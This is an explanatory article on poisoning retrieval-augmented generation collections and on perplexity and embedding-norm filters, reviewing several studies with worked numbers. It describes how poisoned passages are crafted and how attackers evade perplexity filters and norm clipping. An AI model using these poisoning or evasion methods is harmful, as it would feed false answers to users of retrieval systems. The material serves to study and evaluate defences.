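# Perplexity and embedding-norm filters against poisoned documents in retrieval systems, and the clean documents they remove

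## How retrieval systems are poisoned and how the two filters work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents relevant to a question from a collection, and a language model uses them to write its answer. Operators use RAG to give a model facts that are newer than its training data or private to one organisation, and to reduce invented answers. Outsiders can often add to the collection, for example by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page. An attacker who slips a document into the collection can change the system's answers without modifying the model. Such a document is called poisoned, and a document that no attacker planted or altered is called clean.

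Two defences that need little compute each judge a document by a single number. A perplexity filter discards documents whose text a language model finds improbable. A norm filter discards documents whose embedding, the vector that represents the document in the search index, is unusually long. Neither number measures whether the document is true, and both filters remove clean documents, sometimes including the ones that contain the answer.

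### The pipeline

Before a RAG system takes any questions, its operator cuts the source texts into short pieces, which the literature calls documents, passages or texts more or less interchangeably. One test in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia cut into 21,015,324 pieces of 100 words each. A model called an encoder then turns each piece into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The operator stores the vectors in an index.

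When a question arrives, the same encoder, or one trained alongside it, also turns the question into a vector. The system scores every document by how similar its vector is to the question's and takes the k highest, where k is usually 5 or 10. A retriever that compares vectors instead of matching words is called a dense retriever. The system then puts the k documents and the question in a prompt, and the language model generates the answer.

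### What a poisoned document has to do

A poisoned document works only if the retriever returns it for the question under attack and it misleads the model once it is in the prompt. Zou and colleagues set out these two conditions and showed that both are needed by also running attacks that meet only one. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. They planted five poisoned documents per question among 2.7 million clean ones and had the system retrieve five for each question.

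Planted copies of the question filled all the top five places, but the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time because a question contains no false information. Strings of near-random tokens (the words or word fragments a language model processes), tuned to the retriever, took 99% of the places but succeeded only 1% of the time. Text tuned to force an answer out of the language model, without regard to retrieval, never reached the top five. A plausible false paragraph took 48% of the places and produced the wrong answer for 69% of questions. Pasting the question in front of the same kind of paragraph raised these figures to 96% and 97%.

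However, a poisoned document may need little or no tuning to meet the retrieval condition if it is about the right subject. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the false paragraph alone took 99% of the retrieved places and succeeded every time.

Poisoned documents can do more than introduce false facts. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts thirteen attacks by aim. Some make the system return a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question, others make it refuse to answer, and a few make it refuse only when the question contains a trigger such as a company's name.

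### What the poison looks like

For the filters, what matters most is how the attacker met the retrieval condition, because that largely decides what the text looks like.

An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can compute gradients, which estimate how much replacing one token with another would change the similarity score. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, started from an ordinary passage and repeatedly swapped its tokens for ones that brought it closer to a group of questions. The resulting gradient-optimised passage does not read like natural prose. One tuned to questions about basketball includes "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades". A few of these words relate to basketball (Bill Russell, the Chicago Bulls), and the rest are there because they move the passage's vector closer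 to those of the questions.

Gibberish alone can get a document retrieved but can't produce a particular answer, so attackers who want one add readable text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, give an example that opens "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign stadiumlium skinned" and continues with a grammatical claim about school uniforms.

Fluent poison reads like ordinary writing throughout and usually comes from a language model. Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a short text that would lead a reader to a given wrong answer. When the question was who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer was Tim Cook, GPT-4 wrote a short press notice in which Cook "decided to embark on a new journey". The version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever puts the question in front of the text. The question is the only odd feature, and it is also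 written in normal English.

Some attacks fall in between. One of them, AdvDecoding, has a language model propose tokens and keeps those that score well on both naturalness and similarity. The sample that Kim and colleagues show contains the absurd but grammatical sentence "iPhone was created by Steven Spielberg".

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N:

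PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

*zip2zip* (2025), a paper on tokenisation, writes perplexity without logarithms, as the product of the N token probabilities raised to the power −1/N. This form is easier to calculate by hand. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is 0.0025 to the power −1/4, or 4.47. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among four or five tokens. If the last token were instead a strange one with a probability of 0.0001, the product would fall to 0.000001 and the perplexity would rise to 31.6, about seven times the original score.

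A perplexity filter removes documents whose perplexity is above a threshold. A gradient-optimised passage scores very high because it has bizarre tokens throughout, while a press notice written by GPT-4 has none. Averaging also dilutes the effect of each odd token, so the same single substitution in a 100-token document would raise its perplexity by only about 8%.

Perplexities from different models are not directly comparable, partly because the models can use different tokenisers, the components that cut text into tokens. The four-token text above has a total probability of 0.0025 and a perplexity of 4.47. If another model's tokeniser cut the same text into two tokens and that model gave it the same total probability, the perplexity would be 0.0025 to the power −1/2, which is 20.

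*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses untrained models to show that perplexity depends on vocabulary size. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has a perplexity of exactly V, so its perplexity is four times as high with a vocabulary of 200,000 as with one of 50,000, although it has learned nothing in either case. The usual fix is to average over bytes of text instead of tokens, but this helps less than people assume. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that untrained models still score differently on the byte-based measure, which on English web text favours a vocabulary of around 24,000.

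Perplexities also differ between models because of architecture and training data, according to *Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several models' perplexities to detect invented answers and rescales each model's values first. Perplexity can vary even for a single model and text. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the large version of GPT-2, an open language model from 2019, scores the same test text at 19.44 or 16.44, depending on how much preceding text it has for each prediction.

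A perplexity threshold of, say, 200 can't be interpreted without knowing which model produced the scores and how. Zou and colleagues report that they computed perplexity with "the cl100k_base model", but cl100k_base is a tokeniser and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which language model produced their scores.

### Norm, dot product and cosine

The norm filter ignores the text and looks at the vector. The embedding norm, or l2-norm, of a document vector d is its Euclidean length: square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. Retrievers compare d with the question's vector q in one of two ways. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both norms, which leaves only the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors. Hence:

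q · d = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos θ

For any one question, ‖q‖ is the same for every document, so a dot-product retriever ranks documents by ‖d‖ cos θ. A document can rank higher if its embedding points in a direction closer to the question's or has a larger norm.

In a two-dimensional example, the question is (1, 0), document A is (1.2, 0.5) and document B is (1.5, 2.0). A has a norm of 1.3 and B a norm of 2.5. A is much closer in direction to the question, with a cosine of 0.92 against 0.60 for B, so a cosine retriever ranks A first. A dot-product retriever ranks B first, because B scores 1.5 and A scores 1.2. For this reason, attackers who optimise against a dot-product retriever tend to produce long vectors. A norm filter with a threshold of 2 would remove B. Norm clipping keeps the documents but shortens long vectors to a maximum length. Clipped to 1.75, B would score 1.05 and rank below A.

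Many systems scale every vector to length one when they build the index, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. A norm filter does nothing on such an index, as Kumar and Sahaym (2026) note about the norm test they ran in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. An operator could still measure the lengths before scaling, but length no longer affects the ranking, so an attacker has no reason to inflate it.

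Studies differ on whether switching from dot-product to cosine similarity weakens the attacks. Zhang and colleagues found dot-product retrieval more vulnerable because it leaves the attacker more room to optimise, but Zou and colleagues saw little difference. On Natural Questions, their fluent attack succeeded 97% of the time under the dot product and 99% under cosine. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the success rate of their gradient-based version fell from 90% to 83% with cosine. Presumably, the embedding of a document that opens with a copy of the question already points in the right direction, and little of the document's score comes from the embedding's length.

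### Where a filter sits

A document has one perplexity under a given model and one embedding norm under a given retriever, whatever the user asks, so an operator can compute both scores when adding the document to the collection and reject it then. The survey *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes perplexity screening at this stage. Zou and colleagues tested perplexity screening on the whole database, scoring every clean text as well as the poisoned ones.

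The alternative is to let the retriever fetch its top k documents and score only those, just before they go into the prompt. Kumar and Sahaym call this a query-time gate. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) names Microsoft's Prompt Shields and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as commercial products that work at the same stage, though NVIDIA's tool uses classifiers or a language model's judgment rather than perplexity.

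To screen passages, a system can run a language model once over the whole collection at indexing, perhaps 21 million passages, or over the k passages retrieved for each question, which makes the user wait. On a desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym found that computing GPT-2 perplexity for ten candidates took about half a second per question, while a combined duplicate search and norm test took under half a millisecond.

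Mistakes are also easier to undo when the filter runs at query time. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of the Wikipedia passages at indexing makes about 210,000 passages unavailable for every future question. A query-time filter with the same threshold would reject the same passages whenever they were retrieved, but they would still be in the index, and the operator could loosen the threshold the next day.

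A query-time filter leaves gaps in the top k, which systems handle differently. Kim and colleagues retrieved ten documents and replaced any that a filter removed with similar ones, so the model always received ten. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fetches ten documents where the ordinary system would fetch five, removes the suspicious ones and passes on the rest. Its filter looks for clusters of similar documents, but the same approach would work equally well with perplexity or norms. Filtering at indexing has the same effect as replacing removed documents, because the surviving documents move up the ranking.

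Refilling keeps the prompt full, but it can add poisoned documents. Kim and colleagues tested a norm filter with DPR, a retriever with separate encoders for questions and documents. Before filtering, one attack had 145 poisoned documents in the top-ten lists for 200 questions. They report a removal rate of −0.028, which works out to about four more poisoned documents after filtering. The filter had removed clean documents, and poisoned ones had filled some of the empty places.

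### How the experiments keep score

The threshold is the value of a score at which a filter starts to remove documents. Suppose a collection of 1,000 documents contains 20 poisoned ones, and an operator removes everything with a perplexity above some threshold. These are invented counts:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Clean | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

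The miss rate is the share of poisoned documents that the filter lets through, here 2 of 20, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it removes, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Because poisoned documents are rare, 49 of the 67 documents removed, nearly three in four, were clean. Kim and colleagues report a "filtering rate", the fall in the number of poisoned documents among those retrieved, which without refilling is one minus the miss rate. Jiao and colleagues also report this rate, and call the false positive rate the "clean filtering rate". Both teams count only retrieved documents, so their rates are not interchangeable with rates for a whole collection. A filter that removes 5% of a collection could remove far more or far less than 5% of the documents that reach the top ten.

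Lowering the threshold cuts the miss rate and raises the false positive rate. Some defenders therefore set the threshold at a percentile of the scores of known clean documents, which fixes the false positive rate in advance for documents of the same sort. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random poisoned document scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two poisoned documents have perplexities of 150 and 900 and three clean ones have 40, 60 and 200, the poisoned document scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

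The AUROC is 0.83 regardless of where the threshold is set. At a threshold of 100, the filter removes both poisoned documents and one clean one. At 250, it removes one poisoned document and no clean ones. At 1,000, it removes nothing. A high AUROC shows that a useful threshold might exist, but somebody still has to find it without knowing which documents are poisoned. Of 21 defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 did not report the false positive rate at the threshold the defence used.

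The false positive rate also counts all clean documents equally, though most are irrelevant to any given question. A relevant document is a clean one that helps answer the question. The usual measure of whether relevant documents survive filtering is nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results). In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) points, so first place adds 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The score is the total divided by the highest total any ranking could reach, so it lies between 0 and 1.

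Say a question has two relevant documents and the retriever puts them first and third. They score 1.5 points out of a possible 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.92. If a filter removes the document in first place, the other relevant document moves up to second and nDCG@10 falls to 0.39. If the filter instead removes the irrelevant document in second place, nDCG@10 rises to 1. The filter's false positive rate is the same in both cases, because it removes one clean document each time.

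## A 2020 experiment in which the perplexity filter removed half the corpus

Researchers were testing perplexity filters on poisoned text before RAG systems were common. In *Humpty Dumpty: Controlling Word Meanings via Corpus Poisoning* (2020), Roei Schuster, Tal Schuster, Yoav Meri and Vitaly Shmatikov planted text among tweets and simulated a perplexity filter to see whether it could remove the planted text. The filter removed half of the genuine tweets, and one version of the attack still worked almost as well as it had without the filter.

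### Changing what a word means

The attack was on word embeddings, which are vectors like the ones a dense retriever produces, but each represents a single word instead of a passage. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe in effect count which words appear near each other in a large corpus, and give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours.

An attacker who can add text to the corpus can therefore move a word's vector. For example, the attacker could bring a made-up word close to "coffee" by planting short sequences in which the made-up word appears among "cup", "roast" and "espresso". The sequences don't have to contain "coffee". Schuster and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds which neighbours would shift the vector most, then arranges them in sequences around the word to be moved.

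A poisoned document in a RAG collection can do harm only if it is retrieved, and deleting it makes it harmless. The tweets planted in the 2020 attack are never shown to users. They shift the embeddings during training, and the shift remains after the tweets are deleted, until somebody retrains the embeddings. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also distinguishes poisoning that changes what a model has learned from poisoning that changes only the documents it consults. To stop the 2020 attack, a filter has to screen the entire corpus before training, without a question or a short list of retrieved candidates to guide it. RAG systems face training-time attacks too, because the retriever is itself a trained model. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes attacks that implant a hidden response to a trigger in the retriever or the generator.

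Schuster and colleagues tried their attack on a search engine for résumés. Search engines can use word embeddings for query expansion, which adds related words to the user's query so that it also matches documents with different wording. If a made-up word has become a close neighbour of a skill in the embeddings, a search for the skill will also look for the made-up word, and a candidate who has put that word in a résumé can rise in the results. In *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models*, Li, Lv and Nie (2025) describe how newer models have since reshaped query expansion.

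The other applications were a system that picks out names in text and one that translates words. In the translation test, for each of three target languages, the attack worked on more than half of the words the system had previously translated correctly.

### How the planted text evades a perplexity filter

The authors first considered watching for sudden jumps in word frequency, but didn't think it would help. New words turn up on Twitter constantly (their example is "covfefe"), and the attack adds few copies of any existing word. In the résumé attacks, the target word's count rose by at most 13%.

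Perplexity looked like a better signal because the planted sequences are ungrammatical. The authors scored the tweets with a pretrained GPT-2. The filter removed 80% of the planted sequences and 20% of the real corpus.

They saw two problems with the filter. GPT-2 was also trained on public text, so an attacker might poison the model that does the scoring. An attacker could also write sequences with lower perplexity, and the authors went on to do this in several ways, none of which requires knowing which language model the defender uses.

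In the λ-gram version, the attacker builds each sequence from phrases already in the corpus. λ is the number of words on each side that count as neighbours. The attacker places a run of λ words from a real tweet to the left of the made-up word and another to its right, so only the made-up word and the joins around it are strange.

The remaining versions insert "and" at every second position. In and-strict, "and" appears at odd distances from the made-up word, including right beside it. In and-lenient, it appears at even distances, which leaves the places beside the made-up word free for words that help the attack.

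The adjacent positions matter because word2vec gives more weight to close neighbours. A word at distance d has weight 1 − (d − 1)/Γ, where Γ is the window size. With a window of five words, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which total 3 on each side. And-strict can use only distances 2 and 4, whose weights total 1.2, so by this arithmetic it should need 2.5 times as much planted text as the original attack. In the experiment it needed 2.4 times as much. And-lenient keeps 1.8 of the 3, so it should need about 1.7 times as much, but it needed only 1.3 times as much.

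### Cutting at the median

To test whether these versions would survive filtering, the authors simulated what they call a very aggressive defence. They used a random sample of 2 million sentences from the Twitter corpus because computing perplexity for all of it would have taken a lot of computation. They picked 20 target words at random from the 20,000 most frequent and tried to make an invented word the nearest neighbour of each. They then removed every sentence with above-median perplexity and retrained the embeddings on the rest.

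The filter removes every sentence whose perplexity is above the corpus median, so it discards half the sentences even if nobody has poisoned the corpus. The planted sequences are far too few to shift the median noticeably, so the false positive rate is 50% whichever language model is used to compute perplexity, although a different model would remove a somewhat different half.

Losing that much text may be acceptable for training embeddings, because a common word appears in many tweets and any one of them is dispensable. The experiment measured how well the attack survived, but the results table doesn't show how much worse the embeddings became. In a RAG collection, the discarded half could include the only passage that answers a question.

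The table gives the results before and after filtering. Rank is the made-up word's position among the target's nearest neighbours, so a rank of 1 is a complete success for the attacker. Proximity is the similarity of the two words' vectors. The size of the planted set is in the paper's own measure.

| Version of the attack | Average size of planted set | Targets (of 20) with rank below 10 | Median rank | Average proximity | Corpus lost to remove 80% of the planted text |
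|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 41 | 19 → 5 | 1 → none | 0.80 → 0.21 | 20% |
| λ-gram | 81 | 18 → 17 | 1 → 2 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 70% |
| And-lenient | 52 | 18 → 6 | 1 → 670 | 0.73 → 0.36 | 50% |
| And-strict | 99 | 14 → 8 | 2 → 56 | 0.67 → 0.49 | 66% |

Without evasion, the attack got the made-up word to a rank below 10 for 19 of the 20 targets, and filtering cut this to 5. There is no median rank after filtering because more than half of the made-up words appeared fewer than five times in the filtered corpus, too few for the training algorithm to give them a vector. The authors counted their proximity as zero. This favours the filter a little, because if an attacker had moved an existing word, it would not have disappeared from the vocabulary.

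The λ-gram version lost little effectiveness. Its median rank went from 1 to 2, and the number of targets with a rank below 10 fell from 18 to 17. However, the attacker had to plant about twice as much text as in the original attack.

Inserting "and" worked less well. And-lenient was nearly as strong as λ-gram before filtering, but afterwards its median rank was 670 and it succeeded for only 6 targets. And-strict was weaker before filtering, succeeding for 14 targets, and still succeeded for 8 of them afterwards. With only 20 targets, the gap between 6 and 8 could easily be due to chance, but and-strict also had a better median rank and proximity after filtering.

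### The price of removing the poison

The last column of the table gives the share of the original corpus that the filter must discard to remove 80% of the planted text, a figure that doesn't depend on the median threshold. For the original attack this was 20%, or about 400,000 of the 2 million sentences. It rose to 50% for and-lenient, 66% for and-strict and 70% for λ-gram, or 1.4 million sentences. Once the planted sequences resembled ordinary tweets, removing the same share of them required discarding 2.5 to 3.5 times as much clean text.

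A filter should be judged by how much clean text it removes as well as how much poison. A rough measure is the share of clean text lost divided by the share of poison removed. Deleting sentences at random gives a ratio of 1, because removing 80% of the poison would also remove 80% of the clean text. GPT-2 perplexity had a ratio of 0.25 against the original attack and 0.88 against λ-gram, so against λ-gram it was only slightly better than deleting tweets at random.

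In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) planted 50 examples in the training data of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The examples taught it to treat a chosen phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film, as praise, though none of them contained the phrase. Many were not fluent English, so the researchers ranked all 6,970 training examples by their perplexity under the smallest GPT-2. The 622 examples with the highest perplexity included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Removing them would discard about 9% of the clean examples to catch 36% of the poisoned ones, again a ratio of about 0.25. The filter did poorly partly because genuine reviews with complicated sentences also had high perplexity.

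Wallace and colleagues did better by measuring how close each training example's embedding was to those of misclassified test sentences. They found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples by inspecting 1,555 examples, or 22% of the data. However, a defender can only do this after discovering which phrase the attacker chose.

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) also used film reviews. A defender ranking examples by GPT-2 perplexity had to go through about 20,000 to find 80% of the poisoned ones. That would be about 30% of the training data if the authors used the full set of roughly 67,000. They estimated that another type of trigger might require going through 35,000 to 40,000.

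How much clean data a filter removes also depends heavily on the model that does the scoring. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested a filter based on loss, a close relative of perplexity that measures how improbable a model finds the answer attached to a training example. The authors planted 100 mislabelled examples and trained a model on the poisoned data. After two epochs, or passes through the data, they could use that model's losses to remove half of the poison by discarding 6.3% of the training set. With a model that had not yet trained on the data, they had to discard 22.4%, because almost every example had a high loss. After six epochs, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and they had to discard 53.2%, slightly more than if they had removed examples at random.

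When the researchers removed the 6.3% and retrained the model, the attack still caused 35.2% of the targeted test examples to be misclassified, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell by 3.0%. Removing most of the poison doesn't necessarily stop an attack, and an attacker who expects to lose four planted texts in five can plant five times as many. The remaining texts may be enough even in a very large corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments in which success depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made little difference.

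Schuster and colleagues concluded that frequency monitoring and perplexity filtering are both "ineffective". (Their sentence refers to filtering out "low-perplexity" text, evidently a slip for high.) This seems too harsh for the original attack, which the median filter stopped for most targets, though it also removed half the corpus. It is fair for λ-gram, which an attacker who expects a perplexity filter has every reason to use. The authors left the protection of public corpora as an open problem. Two of them, Roei Schuster and Shmatikov, later worked on *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), which deals with documents planted in RAG databases.

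## The 2023 experiment that proposed both filters

Zhong and colleagues, whose basketball gibberish appears earlier, presented their attack in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The attack only adds passages to the collection that a retriever searches and, unlike the attack on tweets, leaves the training data unchanged. In an appendix, they suggested two defences: scoring the text of every passage with GPT-2, and limiting the length of every passage's embedding.

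The second defence in this appendix was norm clipping, which doesn't remove any documents. Later papers, including the one by Kim and colleagues, still cite the appendix for both the perplexity filter and the norm filter.

### A few passages for thousands of questions

Zhong and colleagues wanted their passages to turn up for as many questions as possible, including ones they hadn't seen. They made each passage for a group of similar training questions from Natural Questions, then added the passages to a collection of 2.68 million from Wikipedia. They tested the attack on 3,452 other questions and counted a success each time at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results for a question.

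Each passage was 50 tokens long and unreadable. One passage, for a group of questions such as "what is the richest woman in the us", begins "? ranking is lowest lica gible what est amount iest". The fragments "est" and "iest" presumably appear because so many of the questions contain superlatives.

The main target was Contriever, a dense retriever trained on unlabelled text rather than on questions paired with answers. A single planted passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the test questions, rising to 98.1% with ten passages and 99.4% with 50. The same 50 passages also worked in other collections, reaching the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a finance set.

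The attack was less successful against other retrievers. With 50 passages made for each retriever, it succeeded for 80.9% of questions against a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, 34.3% against ANCE and 18.8% against DPR, the last two both trained on labelled questions. The attack needed 500 passages to reach 50% against all of them. Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, and none worked on BM25, a standard method that matches words instead of comparing vectors.

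These results are now mostly of historical interest because the tests of both defences used Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, compared nine retrievers and found Contriever so unusually easy to attack that it is a poor guide to the others.

Most of the planted passages contained no message. In a separate test, each passage began with a readable slogan about chemtrails, and only the rest was optimised. One such passage reached the top 20 for 11.7% of questions. With ten, at least one of them reached the top 20 for 59.6%. Including a message made the attack weaker, but with ten passages a user would probably still see the slogan within two or three searches.

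### Scoring the passages with GPT-2

For the first defence, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the average log-likelihood of the tokens in each passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative of this average, so removing every passage with an average below −5 is the same as removing every passage with a perplexity above exp(5), or about 148.

The 2023 paper plotted GPT-2's scores for Wikipedia passages and ten planted passages, and reported that the model could separate them "almost perfectly". This is far better than GPT-2 did on the poisoned tweets, where the filter had to discard 20% of the real corpus to remove 80% of the planted text. The clean text and the planted text probably both contributed to the difference. Wikipedia articles are edited prose, while tweets are full of slang and fragments. An optimised passage also has 50 strange tokens in a row.

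The experiment shows that GPT-2 assigns this kind of gibberish a much lower probability than Wikipedia text, but it doesn't test a working filter. It did not include a threshold, so it produced no miss rate or false positive rate.

Ten planted passages are also too few to estimate a miss rate with any precision. A filter that misses 26% of such passages would still catch all ten about one time in twenty. That calculation assumes the passages are independent, but all ten came from the same method and targeted the same retriever.

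The collection is so large that even a small overlap in scores between clean and poisoned passages matters. If one Wikipedia passage in a thousand scored as badly as the poison, the overlap would hardly be visible on a chart, but a filter that caught ten planted passages would also remove about 2,700 clean ones, more than 99% of everything it removed. That loss might be acceptable, especially if the clean passages were mostly tables and lists that nobody asks about, but the experiment provides no way to judge this.

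The researchers warned that an attacker could try to evade this defence by choosing tokens that also make the text read naturally, and they pointed to earlier work in which fluent text had fooled text classifiers.

### Why the planted passages had long vectors

The second defence relies on a side effect of the attack. Contriever ranks passages by the dot product, so a passage p scores ‖q‖ ‖p‖ cos θ for a question q. The attacker can't change ‖q‖, so they can raise the score only by turning the passage's vector towards the question's or making it longer.

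An attacker can turn a document's vector towards a single question's vector until, in principle, the angle between them is zero. This works less well against many questions at once, because their vectors point in different directions and turning towards one means turning away from another. Suppose an attacker targets four questions whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The best compromise is a vector pointing midway between them, which has a cosine of 1/√4, or 0.5, with each question. With n such questions, the cosine would be 1/√n. The vectors of real questions on related subjects are closer together than this, so the limit still applies but is less severe.

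The average score over all the targeted questions, which the attack tries to maximise, leads to the same conclusion. For questions q₁, …, qₙ with average vector q̄,

(1/n) · Σ qᵢ · p = q̄ · p = ‖q̄‖ ‖p‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the passage and the average question. Once the passage points the same way as q̄, cos φ equals 1 and can't go any higher. After that, only a larger ‖p‖ raises the average. The formula puts no upper limit on ‖p‖, although the encoder may make very long vectors hard to produce.

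Suppose a clean passage answers one of the four questions and has a norm of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8 with that question. It scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The planted passage has a cosine of only 0.5, but if its norm is 3, it scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and ranks first. It would outrank the clean passage with any norm above 2.4. It also scores 1.5 on the other three questions, while the clean passage may score close to zero on them.

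A longer embedding vector raises a passage's score only if the cosine between the passage and the question is positive. If the cosine is negative, the extra length lowers the score and moves the passage further down the ranking, so an attacker can't ignore the vector's direction altogether.

Zhong and colleagues plotted the embedding norms of the same ten planted passages against those of Wikipedia passages and found that the planted passages had much larger norms.

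### Clipping the vectors

If the attack depends on a large embedding norm, the operator can clip every embedding to a maximum norm α, which leaves its direction unchanged. In the example, setting α to 1.75 cuts the planted passage's norm from 3 to 1.75 and its score from 1.5 to 0.875. The clean passage's norm is already below the limit, so it keeps its score of 1.2 and returns to first place.

The formula for clipping in the paper is upside down. It multiplies each embedding E(p) by ‖E(p)‖ / min(‖E(p)‖, α), which would lengthen long vectors instead of shortening them. The planted passage's norm would rise from 3 to 5.14, and its score to 2.57. The correct formula is

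E_clip(p) = E(p) · min(‖E(p)‖, α) / ‖E(p)‖

This is almost certainly a misprint and not an error in the experiment. The authors describe a limit close to zero as equivalent to cosine similarity, which is true of the correct formula because it gives every vector the same length. The printed formula would make length matter more than before. The attack also failed in their experiment, as it should if the vectors had become shorter.

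They tried several limits on Contriever and Natural Questions:

| Maximum norm (α) | Attack success | Top-20 retrieval accuracy with no attack | Accuracy lost to clipping (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 99.4% | 56.7% | none |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% | 4.3 |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% | 4.1 |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% | 3.3 |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% | 4.5 |
| Close to 0 (same as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% | 6.9 |

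Retrieval accuracy here is the share of questions for which a relevant passage ranks in the top 20. The 99.4% in the first row matches the earlier result for 50 planted passages.

With a limit of 1.75, planted passages reached the top 20 for 0.6% of questions, or about 21 of the 3,452. The paper describes this as reducing attack success "by 99.4%" with a 6% loss in retrieval performance. Both figures are relative changes. Attack success fell by 98.8 percentage points, from 99.4% before clipping, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

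The authors chose which limits to try after seeing how long the planted vectors were, and an operator who doesn't know whether a collection contains poison can't do that. This matters less here because every limit they tried cut attack success to 7.2% or lower. An operator who had guessed 2.25 or 1.50 instead of 1.75 would still have stopped most of the attack but lost slightly more accuracy.

### What clipping costs

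A loss of 3.3 points means that a net total of about 114 test questions no longer had a relevant passage in the top 20. The operator would face this loss even if nobody ever attacked the system. Switching to cosine similarity would lose 6.9 points, or about 238 questions.

Clipping hurts accuracy because Contriever tends to give relevant passages longer vectors. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (Feng and Watanabe, 2026) reports this tendency and attributes it to Contriever's original training. Feng and Watanabe trained a version of Contriever further while letting the lengths of the passage vectors vary. When they ignored those lengths at search time, its nDCG@10 fell from 0.334 to 0.273.

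They also measured the effect on a complete RAG system in which Flan-T5-Large, a Google language model, wrote the answers. The system gave exactly the right answer to 32.9% of HotpotQA questions when they trained Contriever for the dot product, and to 27.2% when they trained it for cosine similarity. On Natural Questions the gap was only 1.5 points. The accuracy lost by ignoring vector length therefore depends on the questions, and the loss may be larger for questions that need facts from several articles. The cosine version had learned to work without length during training, but a retriever whose vectors an operator clips after training has not.

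How much clipping harms search results also depends on the retriever. When Feng and Watanabe built a retriever from the language model Qwen3, it failed to learn a useful connection between embedding length and relevance, and using length at search time made its results worse. Clipping the embeddings of such a retriever might do no harm.

Accuracy in the table doesn't fall steadily as the limit gets tighter. It is 52.4% at 2.25 and a point higher at 1.75, even though the lower limit shortens all the vectors that the higher one does, plus others. This may be because a lower limit pushes both relevant passages and irrelevant ones with long vectors out of the top 20, making room for other passages. The net effect could be to raise or lower accuracy, and with differences this small, chance may also play a part.

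### An attacker who expects clipping

The planted passages in this test were apparently the ones made to fool the retriever when it didn't clip embedding norms. Their makers had no reason to keep the norms small, so clipping removed most of the passages' advantage. An attacker who knew about the limit would put more effort into the direction of the embeddings, and the results don't show how well that would work.

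Zhong and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, warning that poison aimed at a narrower set of questions might be harder to detect from its norm. The geometry supports this warning, because a passage can get closer to all of its target questions when they are fewer and more alike, so its vector doesn't have to be as long to score highly. If the planted passage in the example had targeted only one question and reached a cosine of 0.96, it would score 1.68 after clipping at 1.75, well above the clean passage's 1.2. Even at the clean passage's norm of 1.5, it would score 1.44.

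Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the 2023 attack against MiniLM, a retriever that ranks by cosine similarity, with one planted passage for each question. The passages had an average cosine of 0.96 with their questions, so a value that high is realistic. They ranked first every time, even though each also carried a fixed harmful statement. Poisoning can therefore succeed against cosine similarity, despite the 0.0% in the last row of the table. The passages behind that figure were made for broad groups of questions and for a dot-product retriever, and they stopped working when the length of their embeddings no longer counted.

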